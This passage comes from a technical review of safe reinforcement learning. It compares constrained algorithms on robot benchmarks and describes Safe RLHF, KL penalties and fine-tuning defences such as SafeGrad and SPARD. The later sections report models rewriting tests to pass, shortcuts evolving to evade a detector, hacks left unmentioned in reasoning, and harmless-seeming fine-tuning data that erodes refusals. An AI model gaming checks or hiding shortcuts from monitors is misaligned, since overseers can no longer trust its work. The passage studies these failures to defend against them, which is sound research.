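| PPO-Lagrangian | 9.4 | 22.5 | 5,136 | 3,211 | 28.9 | 1,768 |
| PPO-Lagrangian with PID | 6.1 | 21.8 | 2,234 | 3,205 | 26.2 | 1,417 |
| P3O | 5.7 | 17.1 | 1,215 | 3,123 | 21.2 | 11 |

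C-TRPO had less regret than CPO on six of the eight tasks, but most of the large improvements came from Velocity tasks. On AntVelocity, C-TRPO had less than a fifth of CPO's regret and earned almost the same reward. On PointGoal, its regret was only 3% lower, and its final cost was above 25, the benchmark's usual limit.

P3O's loss of reward varies just as much between tasks. On three of the four Velocity tasks, it had the lowest regret of all ten algorithms, and its reward was within 7% of the highest. On the navigation task RacecarCircle, it earned a reward of 0.9, compared with 30.3 for C-TRPO. On CarButton, its regret was nearly twice C-TRPO's. Although the overall averages don't show it, P3O looks like the best choice in this study for a plain speed limit.

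The main figures are interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. This keeps a few extreme runs from dominating the average, but it also omits the worst quarter, which may be what a designer most needs to see in a safety comparison.

To test whether C-TRPO's rule for returning to normal updates after a violation was the only reason it was safer than CPO, Milosevic and colleagues added the rule to CPO and removed it from C-TRPO. The rule made both algorithms safer, but C-TRPO without it still had less regret than CPO with it, so the barrier in the trust region must account for part of the improvement.

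### The final policy at a limit of zero: the SB-TRPO comparison

Wagner and colleagues set the limit to zero and compared SB-TRPO with ten other algorithms on seven tasks, using the hardest level of each navigation task. They trained for 20 million steps with five seeds and judged each algorithm by its last 50 episodes.

Besides the safety probability, they report a measure called safe reward. This is the average reward over all episodes, with the reward of any episode that contains a violation set to zero. The results for Point Goal include:

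| Algorithm | Safe reward | Safety probability | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 2.2 | 0.34 | 88 |
| SB-TRPO | 1.6 | 0.68 | 18 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1.3 | 0.47 | 42 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.09 | 0.79 | 17 |
| P3O | −0.02 | 0.64 | 36 |
| CPO | −1.3 | 0.86 | 9.3 |
| C-TRPO | −2.2 | 0.88 | 8.7 |

CPO and C-TRPO were the safest algorithms in the table, but they failed at the task. An agent in a Goal task loses reward by moving away from the target, so a negative total is worse than standing still. Videos of the similar Car Goal task show agents trained with these two algorithms avoiding the area where the goals and hazards are.

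SB-TRPO was safer than PPO-Lagrangian by about three standard errors. Its lead in safe reward was well below the standard deviation of PPO-Lagrangian's safe reward across seeds, which was 1.1. The evidence therefore supports the claim that SB-TRPO is safer at similar useful performance, but not that it earns more safe reward.

Safe reward can also mislead unless it is read alongside the safety probability. FOCOPS has the highest safe reward in the table even though two thirds of its episodes contained a violation, because it earned so much reward in the others. The measure also scores an unsafe episode as zero, which is better than the score for a safe episode with a negative reward.

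On each of the four Goal and Push tasks, the algorithm with the highest safety probability (0.84 to 0.93) had a negative safe reward. Even these agents, which had stopped pursuing the task, violated the constraint in 7% to 16% of episodes. SB-TRPO earned a positive reward on all four tasks, with safety probabilities of 0.66 to 0.79.

The methods did much better on the easier tasks. SB-TRPO and CPO both completed 99% of Car Circle episodes without a violation, but SB-TRPO earned a safe reward of 7.5, compared with 0.96 for CPO. On the hopping robot's Velocity task, both had a safety probability of 1.0 and nearly the same reward.

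### What happened when the limit rose to 15

Wagner and colleagues retrained four of the older algorithms with a limit of 15. Each cell below gives the safe reward followed by the safety probability:

| Algorithm | Car Circle, limit 0 | Car Circle, limit 15 | Point Goal, limit 0 | Point Goal, limit 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 11; 0.81 | 6.8; 0.44 | 0.09; 0.79 | −0.18; 0.82 |
| CPO | 0.96; 0.99 | 8.3; 0.54 | −1.3; 0.86 | 0.29; 0.69 |
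| C-TRPO | 0.54; 0.97 | 11; 0.69 | −2.2; 0.88 | 1.2; 0.66 |

Their conclusion that the easier tasks became less safe for little extra reward fits TRPO-Lagrangian well, but not CPO or C-TRPO. On Car Circle, safe reward rose about ninefold for CPO and about twentyfold for C-TRPO, even though far fewer of their episodes counted towards it.

On Point Goal, C-TRPO with a limit of 15 came close to SB-TRPO, which had a safe reward of 1.6 and a safety probability of 0.68. Much of SB-TRPO's lead over CPO and C-TRPO therefore seems to come from the zero limit, which traps those two methods in recovery steps.

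The right amount of slack depends on the task, so loosening the limit does not always help. On the swimming robot's Velocity task, raising the limit to 15 cut CPO's safety probability from 0.99 to 0.001. We would expect this from the earlier result on optimal costs. If the best policy uses the whole allowance, and the agent can gain a little extra reward by briefly speeding in every episode, then almost every episode will include a violation.

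### Where other comparisons change the ranking

CPO looks cautious when the limit is zero, but it can exceed a limit of 25 in most episodes. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained five algorithms on PointGoal1 with a limit of 25 and six seeds. In the last fifth of training, only 26% of CPO's episodes stayed within the limit. Those episodes earned an average reward of 19.2, the highest of the five algorithms.

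Their own method, SteinGate, uses CPO's updates but switches to reducing the cost when the distribution of recent episode costs differs too much from a safe reference. It kept 99% of episodes within the limit, with an average reward of 9.8. Measuring the share of episodes within the limit favours SteinGate, because it is designed to prevent individual high-cost episodes, while CPO controls only the average cost. The gap was smaller on PointCircle1, where CPO kept 78% of episodes within the limit and the two methods earned almost the same reward.

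Two other comparisons come from papers that present a benchmark rather than a new algorithm. In *GUARD*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) gave seven constrained algorithms the same network size and underlying trust-region method, so that only the safety component differed. They also tuned the settings specific to each algorithm. The robots include a drone and two arms, and some hazards, called ghosts, move towards the robot.

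They set the target cost to zero, as Wagner and colleagues did, but found almost the opposite pattern. In four representative setups, Lagrangian methods were the safest and gave up reward when necessary. CPO and PCPO earned nearly as much reward as unconstrained training but were less safe, especially on robots with many joints. The target cost can't explain the disagreement with the SB-TRPO study, since both studies set it to zero. Differences in the robots, code or tuning could, but neither paper includes an experiment that separates these causes.

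Zhao and colleagues are less consistent about safety layers, learned components that correct each action before the robot carries it out. In their overall summary, they describe these as better at reducing cost than CPO, PCPO and Lagrangian methods, but in their comparison of categories they rank them as the least safe. Differences between robots could explain both assessments. A safety layer with a linear model of the cost worked well on the drone and the three-joint arm, but costs rose sharply on Ant, whose movements are harder to predict. The safety-layer methods also ran without any constraint for the first third of training, which would make them unsuitable wherever violations during training matter.

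*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) replaces robot tasks with industrial planning problems, such as scheduling power stations, managing stock and blending materials. A conventional optimisation program can compute the best reward that satisfies every constraint in these problems, so the researchers could compare each algorithm with a known optimum, which Safety Gymnasium does not provide.

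Ramanujam and colleagues tested eight algorithms and called one Pareto-efficient if no other had both a higher reward and a lower cost. The best algorithm overall is the one that was best across the widest range of possible weightings of reward against safety. Of the eight environments they discuss in detail, TRPO-Lagrangian was Pareto-efficient in seven and best overall in three, more than any other algorithm. CPO was Pareto-efficient in one and best overall in none. The researchers acknowledge that their scaling can shrink large violations and so favour algorithms with a high reward.

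In three of the eight environments, no algorithm came within 35% of the best possible reward while keeping its cost below 25. These environments involve decisions such as which machine runs which task, and gradient methods work poorly on them because a small change in an action can suddenly make a plan infeasible.

P3O had little regret on the Velocity tasks but was less reliable here. In four of the eight environments, its cost in evaluation differed greatly from its cost at the end of training. FOCOPS had the same problem in three. A training curve that stays below the limit is therefore not enough to show that the finished policy is safe.

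### Who ran the tests, and with what code

C-TRPO, SB-TRPO and SteinGate all did well in comparisons that their own developers designed. This affects which tasks, limits and measures appear and how much effort goes into tuning each algorithm, though it doesn't make the results wrong. Wagner and colleagues, for example, chose SB-TRPO's safety setting, β = 0.75, after a light search over values from 0.6 to 0.9. They ran the older algorithms with the SafePO library's default settings, except that they set the limit to zero.

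Tuning doesn't seem to fully explain SB-TRPO's advantage, because changing β didn't remove it. As β varied, SB-TRPO traded reward for safety along a nearly straight line, and most of the older algorithms fell below that line or earned negative reward.

Another implementation choice, how SB-TRPO estimates how good an action was, had a larger effect. It can do this directly from the rewards that followed or with a trained network. On Car Goal, switching to the network with the same β raised the safe reward from 1.4 to 5.9 and lowered the safety probability from 0.66 to 0.40. Raising β to 0.8 made the two versions' results much more similar.

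Two implementations of the same algorithm can also give different results. Ji and colleagues compared their SafePO library with older code on ten tasks. On PointGoal1, SafePO's PPO-Lagrangian earned 47% of unconstrained PPO's reward and exceeded the cost limit by 50%, while the version in the older Safety Starter Agents library earned 66% and stayed 23% below the limit. On CarButton1, the original FOCOPS code earned 53% of PPO's reward at six times the limit, while SafePO's version earned 4% at 1.2 times the limit. These differences are as large as many of those between algorithms, so results from separate papers shouldn't go into a single ranking.

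### How to read a results table when choosing a method

The timing of the safety measurements is the most important thing to check. For example, the final safety probabilities in the SB-TRPO study don't measure violations during training, which matter to someone training a physical robot.

The limit in the table should match the one the system will have to meet. CPO and C-TRPO go from overly cautious to productive when the limit rises from 0 to 15, so their results at one limit do not reliably predict their results at the other. P3O's results also differ between speed limits and obstacles, so a row for a similar task is more useful than an average over all tasks.

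Reward shows whether a safe agent is doing anything useful. In the Point Goal table, P3O, CPO and C-TRPO have negative safe rewards, and TRPO-Lagrangian's 0.09 is indistinguishable from zero because its standard deviation is 0.29. That leaves FOCOPS, SB-TRPO and PPO-Lagrangian, of which SB-TRPO is clearly the safest. Nearly a third of its episodes still contained a violation, so a designer who can accept no violations would also need a safety filter.

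Small differences between methods mean little with only five or six seeds. A large spread between seeds is a warning, because a designer who trains only once may get a run much worse than the average. Before choosing, it is worth running the two or three most promising algorithms on the real task, with several seeds and the same tuning effort for each, and checking the worst run.

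## Constraints in the reinforcement learning of language models

In the robot benchmarks, the simulator registers every contact with a hazard, so the cost is exact. Nobody can write an exact rule for whether text is harmful. Developers of language models therefore train one neural network to score helpfulness and another to score harm, and use these scores as the reward and the cost.

The rest of the CMDP carries over directly. The language model is the policy, the user's prompt is the state and the whole answer is a single action, so an episode usually lasts one step and needs no discounting. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses only a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. The constrained version adds the cost model and a limit on cost.

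### How Safe RLHF works

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, introduced what they believe was the first combination of safe reinforcement learning and RLHF. One round of their method goes as follows:

1. Crowdworkers label each answer as safe or harmful. A safe answer must pose no risk in any of 14 categories. The crowdworkers also rank answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed reply ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness.
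2. A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. It gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that people will prefer the first answer. A difference of 2, for example, means 88%.
3. A cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings in the same way, but also from the safety labels, which push the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below zero.
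4. PPO trains the language model on the two scores, with a Lagrangian multiplier on the cost.
5. From the second round on, researchers also look for prompts that make the model misbehave, and add them to the training data.

The safety labels in the third step matter because rankings determine only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score would fit the rankings equally well, so a limit of zero would be arbitrary. The labels set the zero point at the boundary between safe and harmful answers. Dai and colleagues also tried using the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, without the rankings, but this was much less effective at reducing harm.

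Crowdworkers also agreed with each other more often when asked about helpfulness and safety separately (69% and 67% of the time, respectively) than when asked for a single overall preference (62%).

### What three rounds of Safe RLHF achieved

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small model that follows instructions but has little safety training. On their evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of its answers harmful, and 2.45% after three rounds of training. When human evaluators compared the two models, the trained one scored 364 Elo points higher for helpfulness and 238 higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, it would win about 89% and 80% of direct comparisons, respectively.

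These gains come from the whole procedure, including three rounds of new data, so they don't show how much the multiplier contributed. To test that separately, Dai and colleagues replaced the multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Harmlessness suffered at weights of 0.5 or less, and helpfulness at weights of 5 or more. The moderate weights, 1 and 2, still improved the model less than Safe RLHF did, as judged by GPT-4.

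The human labels make the drop in harmful answers much more convincing, because the cost model did not produce them. However, the result applies to single answers from one small model, on prompts the researchers chose. Dai and colleagues recommend additional checks before and after the model answers.

### An average limit on a score that can be negative

Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as a limit on the cost of every answer to every prompt. They found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead, with an adjustable offset to make the limit stricter.

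For robots, an average limit of zero rules out all violations because costs are never negative. Here safe answers have negative costs, which can cancel out the costs of harmful ones. If 95 answers each have a cost of −1 and five each have a cost of 19, the average is zero, so the model meets a limit of zero despite giving five harmful answers. Before any safety training, the costs of Alpaca-7B's answers were spread almost evenly on either side of zero, so even a model that is harmful half the time might be close to that limit. The offset reduces this problem but does not cap the number of harmful answers.

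One advantage of negative costs in a Lagrangian method is that the multiplier can fall again once most answers are safe, instead of staying high as it does with a zero limit and non-negative costs.

Several later methods replace the constraint on average cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists two of them, HC-RLHF, which requires the constraint to hold with high confidence, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. These changes address sampling error and the offsetting of high costs by low ones, but both methods still rely on the cost model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which introduced HC-RLHF, counts an answer as harmful when the trained cost model scores it above zero, so the constraint can hold with high confidence even when the model scores harmful answers as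 safe.

### Optimistic updates and the last model

As with robots, alternating updates of the policy and multiplier can oscillate. Many guarantees apply only to an average over training, but a developer releases a single model, usually the last. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) proposes a method whose guarantee covers the last model.

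When two variables are trained against each other, they can move away from the solution. In the simplest case, one variable is updated to raise the product xy and the other to lower it. The solution is at zero, but each step is at right angles to the direction of the solution, so the variables spiral outwards. With a step size of 0.1, their distance from the solution grows by about 0.5% per step, or 64% after 100 steps.

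An optimistic update predicts the next gradient and uses the prediction to correct the current step. In its simplest form, it replaces the current gradient gₜ with

2gₜ − gₜ₋₁

which assumes that the gradient will change by as much as it did last time. Applying this to both variables in the example makes them spiral inwards instead. After 100 steps, the distance has shrunk to about 60% of its starting value.

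For the multiplier, the correction is closely related to PID control. Over a whole run, the differences between successive gradients add up to a term proportional to the current violation. Together with the running total of violations, this term gives the proportional–integral controller of Stooke and colleagues with equal coefficients. The match is exact only if the multiplier never reaches its floor and the algorithm updates it directly. In their experiment, Li and colleagues update its logarithm instead.

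Under the main theorem, the last policy and the last multiplier both converge to the optimum, and the remaining error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. The theorem assumes that some policy satisfies every constraint by some margin, that the scores are bounded, and that the starting model gives every possible answer a positive probability. It also requires the algorithm to choose the probability of every answer freely and solve each update exactly.

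A real language model can't do that, because all its answers depend on the same weights. For this case, Li and colleagues prove only that the final policy is near the best one the network can represent. The remaining gap depends on the errors in each update and on the smallest probability the model gives any answer. That probability is tiny for an answer hundreds of words long, so the bound may be of little use for a real model.

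Li and colleagues illustrate the method with a choice between two answers, where the more rewarding one may appear at most 30% of the time. Standard updates oscillated around this value, while the optimistic version settled on it. They then trained Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 prompts, using the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues released. The optimistic version finished with higher reward and better safety scores than the standard one.

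That experiment deliberately used large step sizes to make standard training unstable. It shows that the optimistic method tolerates large steps better, but not that it would beat a well-tuned standard run. The implementation also applies the correction only to the multiplier, whereas the theorem covers predictions for both the multiplier and the policy. The same reward and cost models provided the training signal and the final scores, so the results contain no independent evidence that the answers were less harmful.

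### The KL penalty limits change, not harm

Most RLHF training includes another restriction, a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the penalised reward as

r = r_model − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r_model is the reward model's score, π is the current policy, π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. This uses the same measure of difference as CPO's trust region, but a trust region moves along with the policy, while the reference model stays fixed.

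The penalty is meant to keep the language model's answers within the range where the reward model is accurate. A reward model learns from the answers of an earlier model, and it may badly overrate answers unlike those. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that, with an ordinary reward model, training with the penalty produced a much better policy than training without it.

The KL penalty is the same for harmful and harmless changes of the same size. Raising the share of answers that contain dangerous instructions from 1% to 10% adds about 0.14 to the KL divergence, the same as raising the share that open with a greeting from 1% to 10%. Staying close to the reference model also gives no protection if that model is already unsafe. If the reference model is Alpaca-7B, a policy identical to it has a KL divergence of zero and gives harmful answers about half the time.

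The best policy under the penalty has a simple formula when the algorithm can choose every probability freely:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

Training with a penalty for moving away from the reference model multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose the penalty's strength, β, is 0.05, the value Li and colleagues use in their two-answer example, and harmful answers earn 0.2 more reward than safe ones. The odds of a harmful answer then rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which increases the share of harmful answers from 1% to 36%. A stronger penalty would prevent this, but it would also hold back every useful change. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* found good policies far from the reference model after training the reward model not to overrate unfamiliar answers.

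In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that the KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose the reward model overrates one worthless answer by 10,000 units. Raising that answer's probability from one in a billion to one in a thousand adds 10 to the average reward but only about 0.013 to the KL divergence, and 99.9% of the model's answers stay as they were. Kwa and colleagues found that the errors of the reward models they tested were consistent with light tails, for which the penalty works better, but they warn that future sources of reward may differ.

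Some developers now omit the KL penalty when a fixed rule can check the answer, as in mathematics, because the penalty slows training. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) propose penalising the size of the policy gradient instead. They argue that a policy exploiting an error in the reward often sits on a narrow peak, where small changes in the answer sharply alter the score. In one of their runs, a small model learned to fool the language model grading its mathematics, and its true score collapsed. The gradient penalty prevented this and outperformed the KL penalty across their experiments. They acknowledge that they have not shown it would keep training away from broad regions where the reward is wrong.

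### A cost model that misses 5% of harmful answers

All these methods constrain the measured cost, and a learned cost model makes mistakes. The first cost model in Safe RLHF correctly classified 95.6% of its test answers as safe or harmful. Accuracy was lower in the second round (84.5%) and third round (85.9%), after the researchers had begun adding prompts designed to expose weaknesses. These figures count both harmful answers classified as safe and safe answers classified as harmful as errors.

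If a cost model misses 5% of harmful answers, training against it can leave far more than 5% of the original harm. Suppose half of the reference model's answers to risky prompts are harmful, and the cost model flags 95% of those. Then 50% of all answers are safe, 47.5% are harmful and flagged, and 2.5% are harmful and missed. Suppose also that a harmful answer gets 1 more unit of reward than a safe one, because it does what the user asked, and that the constraint allows at most 1% of answers to be flagged.

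With a constraint, the formula for the best policy becomes

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp((r(y) − λ·c(y))/β)

where c is 1 for flagged answers and 0 for all others. The multiplier rises until only 1% of answers are flagged, but it has no effect on the harmful answers that the cost model misses. They keep their full reward advantage. The result depends on β:

| KL penalty, β | Harmful without the constraint | Flagged with the constraint | Harmful with the constraint |
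|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 1% | 28% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 1% | 88% |

In every row, the developer sees the same successful result: 1% of answers are flagged. With β = 0.5, the constraint reduces harm from 88% to 28%, but the cost model now misses 96% of the harmful answers. The original miss rate of 5% applied to the reference model's answers, and training has changed the mix of answers to one that the cost model judges poorly.

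If the reward did not favour harmful answers, the same constraint would leave 5.7% of answers harmful. Most of the damage therefore comes from combining a reward that favours harm with a measure that misses some harmful answers. Weakening the KL penalty makes the problem worse.

Real training may do better than this calculation predicts, since penalising flagged answers can also make a network less likely to give similar answers that the cost model misses. Training may also stop before reaching the optimum. But a network can also learn to give kinds of harmful answer that were almost absent at the start, which a calculation with fixed groups leaves out.

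### Reward hacking in programming tasks

Reward hacking means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. Researchers often study it in programming tasks, where they can check whether the model really solved the problem.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked models to combine a set of numbers into an expression that equals a target. The models could edit both the solution file and the file that tests it. They earned reward if the test passed, so they could either solve the problem or rewrite the test to accept anything. The researchers also computed the true score but did not use it in training.

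Of eight models trained by reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, after discarding those that failed the test. About 1.2% of the remaining solutions were cheats that had passed the test. During later reinforcement learning, two larger models that had not cheated before cheated in 80% to 90% of attempts, and in over 96% at the final evaluation. Another model of similar size, Llama-3.1-8B, hardly cheated.

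This experiment had no cost constraint, but training amplified a rare behaviour that the measure counted as success, much as in the table. The filter failed along with the reward because both relied on the same test. The models differed, so a gap in the measure does not guarantee that a model will learn to exploit it.

*HACKTRACE* (2026) tested penalties by training models to write code that had to pass visible tests, and subtracting a penalty from the reward when a detector found a shortcut. One penalty used HACKTRACE, a detector trained on examples of shortcut behaviour, and another relied on the models' self-reports. The models then attempted 60 new problems.

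With a penalty weight of 1 or less, a detected shortcut could still score higher than an honest failure. For example, if passing earns 1, failing earns 0 and the weight is 0.5, a detected shortcut earns 0.5. After 120 training steps, the shortcut rate was 30% to 39% at a weight of 1. At a weight of 0.5, it was 81% with HACKTRACE and 53% with self-reports. After longer training at a weight of 1, the model trained with HACKTRACE stopped taking shortcuts and solved 21.3% of problems honestly, while the model trained with self-reports took shortcuts 50.9% of the time and solved 12.5% honestly.

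A stronger penalty suppresses shortcuts only while the detector detects them. The same paper tested a word-frequency detector with a penalty weight of 10. The detector initially ranked a random shortcut as more suspicious than a random honest solution 96% of the time, but by step 240 this had fallen to 14%, far worse than guessing. By then the shortcuts contained few comments, and 339 of 344 received a low score. Shortcuts made up 46% of the passing solutions in training, even though the measured penalty was low. The HACKTRACE detector, which was not part of the penalty in that run, still flagged 96% of the shortcuts.

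Training that acts on a model's written reasoning can also change what the model discloses. In a small run that Google analysed, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, while the share of reward hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

How training uses the detector's signal also matters. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) compared several ways of using the same shortcut signal in programming tasks. Scaling down what the model learns from suspected shortcuts worked better than subtracting a penalty set by a language model judge, though scaling down still depends on finding the shortcuts.

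### Updating the measure and checking it independently

Training changes the kinds of answer a model gives, so one remedy is to change the measure as well. Safe RLHF does this between rounds, by collecting new answers and training a new cost model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, Dynalize, that does it during training. A language model periodically reads recent answers, looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour, and writes a penalty for each. A judge then applies the penalties to every new answer.

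Researchers tested Dynalize on clinical counselling and creative writing. Training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward, but performance on outside benchmarks eventually fell. Dynalize allowed longer training and gave better results on those benchmarks. It also suppressed habits that otherwise spread to most answers. The gains remained even after the researchers retrained the reward model on the habits they had found, so correcting the reward model once was not enough. However, such a method can penalise only what the language model reading the answers detects.

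The most useful check on a finished model is a measure that was not used in training, such as the human labels in Safe RLHF or the unused detector in *HACKTRACE*. Reviewers should sample the answers that the cost model passed as safe, since these include the harmful answers that exploit its errors. In the example with β = 0.5, about 27% of the passed answers are harmful, so a random sample of 20 has a 99.8% chance of including at least one. Rarer failures need larger samples. If reviewers find no harm in 299 randomly chosen answers, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, but only for prompts like the ones they sampled.

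## Keeping safety training intact while fine-tuning a language model

Developers usually train a finished language model further. A company may fine-tune it on its own documents, and some providers sell fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer uploads examples and the provider trains the model and hosts the result. As in the one-weight problem, further training without the constraint can move the model back across the safety boundary. To keep the model safe, a provider can keep enforcing a constraint during fine-tuning, but has to know which updates weaken the safety training.

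### Harmless data can weaken refusals

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on ordinary instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly made models refuse fewer harmful requests, although the data contained nothing malicious. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes this result and a 2024 study in which He and colleagues traced much of the damage to a small part of the data. They chose 100 harmless examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful examples and differed from those of refusals. After fine-tuning on these, the model answered more than 70% of harmful requests (the attack success rate), compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples.

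Newer models have the same weakness. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on 3,000 random examples from Dolly. The attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 12.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 3.2% to 9.8% for LLaMA-3.1-8B. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on school maths problems reduced safety substantially, though less than fine-tuning on harmful data did.

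The size of the effect varies a lot. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models on 100 random maths problems and scored their answers to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. The average score for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 1.24 to about 3.5. The average for LLaMA-3.2-3B rose from 1.11 to 1.38 when they trained all its weights, but did not rise under LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them.

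Single results deserve caution, because most researchers train only once per setting. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) points out that studies even disagree on whether more passes through the data do more harm.

### How SafeGrad removes the opposing part of an update

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, apply projection to the case in which a customer's data may include harmful examples. The provider keeps a small set of harmful prompts for checking safety, 100 in most of their experiments. Each training step goes as follows:

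1. The program computes the update that would most improve the customer's task on a batch of the customer's data.
2. It computes the update that would most improve safety on a batch of the provider's prompts.
3. If the inner product of the two updates is negative, they conflict, and the program removes from the task update the part that opposes the safety update.
4. It adds the safety update, multiplied by a weight ρ, and changes the model's weights by the total.

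The sign is the reverse of the one in earlier sections because both updates here point towards improvement.

Suppose the task update is (3, −1) and the safety update is (0, 1). Their inner product is −1, so they conflict. The projection removes the conflicting component, (0, −1), from the task update, leaving (3, 0). With ρ = 1, the safety step then makes the total (3, 1). Adding the original updates without projection would have given (3, 0), which neither helps nor harms safety.

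The difference grows as the conflict gets stronger. If the task update were (3, −4), the plain sum would be (3, −3), a step that makes the model less safe. SafeGrad's step would still be (3, 1), because the projection removes the part of the task update that opposes safety, however large it is.

For SafeGrad's safety objective, Yi and colleagues use the KL divergence between the original model's answers to the safety prompts and those of the model in training. The two models start out identical, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero. The first step is therefore ordinary fine-tuning, and the correction begins only once the model has drifted. This objective also pulls the model back towards the original model's behaviour, including any harmful answers the original already gave.

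However, this objective needs very little data. With only 10 safety prompts, a model trained with SafeGrad gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 31.5% when the safety objective was ordinary training on written refusals.

### Results by share of harmful data

Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples, mostly film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and varied the share of harmful examples. They then gave the model 1,000 harmful prompts and used a classifier to flag unsafe answers. SafeInstr mixes safety examples into the customer's data, and Lisa alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety data while limiting how far each phase can move the weights. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers:

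| Method | 5% harmful data | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 34.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 54.1 | 53.8 |
| SafeInstr | 3.1 | 16.7 | 24.2 | 32.7 | 37.5 |
| Lisa | 13.1 | 26.8 | 36.5 | 43.3 | 44.5 |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

Mixing in safety examples works as well as SafeGrad when only 5% of the data is harmful. At that share, the 100 safety examples outnumber the harmful ones two to one. At 25%, they no longer outweigh the harmful examples, which number 250. SafeGrad's results barely change as the harmful share rises, as the example with (3, −4) would suggest, and its average accuracy on the reviews was only about half a point below that of plain fine-tuning. However, in one comparison, its GPU memory use multiplied by its running time was nearly four times that of plain fine-tuning.

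The table has no column for harmless data, but Yi and colleagues measured the conflict for it using cosine similarity, the inner product of the two gradients divided by the product of their lengths. It was 0.02 with no harmful examples, −0.05 when a quarter were harmful and −0.16 when all were. They conclude that harmless data causes no conflict. If so, a projection has nothing to remove when the data is harmless, even though Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on such data weakens refusals.

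Other papers report different results. *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) found gradients that weaken safety on harmless maths data, even with methods designed to prevent this. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, saw conflict in a large fraction of steps when fine-tuning on film reviews, although they used a different safety objective. An average of 0.02 is compatible with conflict in nearly half of all steps, so the average alone can't show whether SafeGrad has conflicts to correct on harmless data.

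*Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Llama3-8B after fine-tuning on clean maths data. Without a defence, 15.1% of the model's answers were unsafe, compared with 13.1% with SafeGrad, a small improvement.

### SPARD: a stated limit on the safety loss

SafeGrad corrects the direction of each step but never checks how unsafe the model has become in total, so it sets no limit on that total. *SPARD* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) formulates training as minimising the task loss subject to an explicit limit τ on the safety loss, which is measured on safe answers to harmful prompts.

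After each task step, the program measures the safety loss. If it exceeds τ, the program moves the weights back along the safety gradient by

(safety loss − τ) / ‖safety gradient‖²

times that gradient. This is the same correction as PCPO's, with ordinary distance between weights.

In practice, Chen and colleagues cap this multiple at the learning rate, 0.00005. If the excess is 0.05 and the gradient has a length of 1, the full correction would be a thousand times larger than the cap allows. So the method often works more like a switch, adding a small safety step whenever the loss is over the limit. Removing the cap cut the average attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B from 9.5% to 5.0%, but maths accuracy fell from 85.8% to 81.9%.

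Chen and colleagues select safety examples that resemble the customer's data but differ from one another, since near-duplicates cover too few kinds of harm. With randomly chosen examples, the attack success rate was 15.9% instead of 9.5%. Their pool of safe answers came from the same four collections as the harmful examples they were defending against, so the defence would probably work less well against an unfamiliar attack.

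Chen and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both retested SafeGrad, and their rankings conflict. All the figures below are percentages of unsafe answers after fine-tuning on data with about 10% harmful examples:

| Test | Plain fine-tuning | SafeGrad | SPARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues: Gemma-3-4B, film reviews | 51.0 | 3.9 | not tested |
| Chen and colleagues: Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 87.9 | 30.2 | 9.5 |
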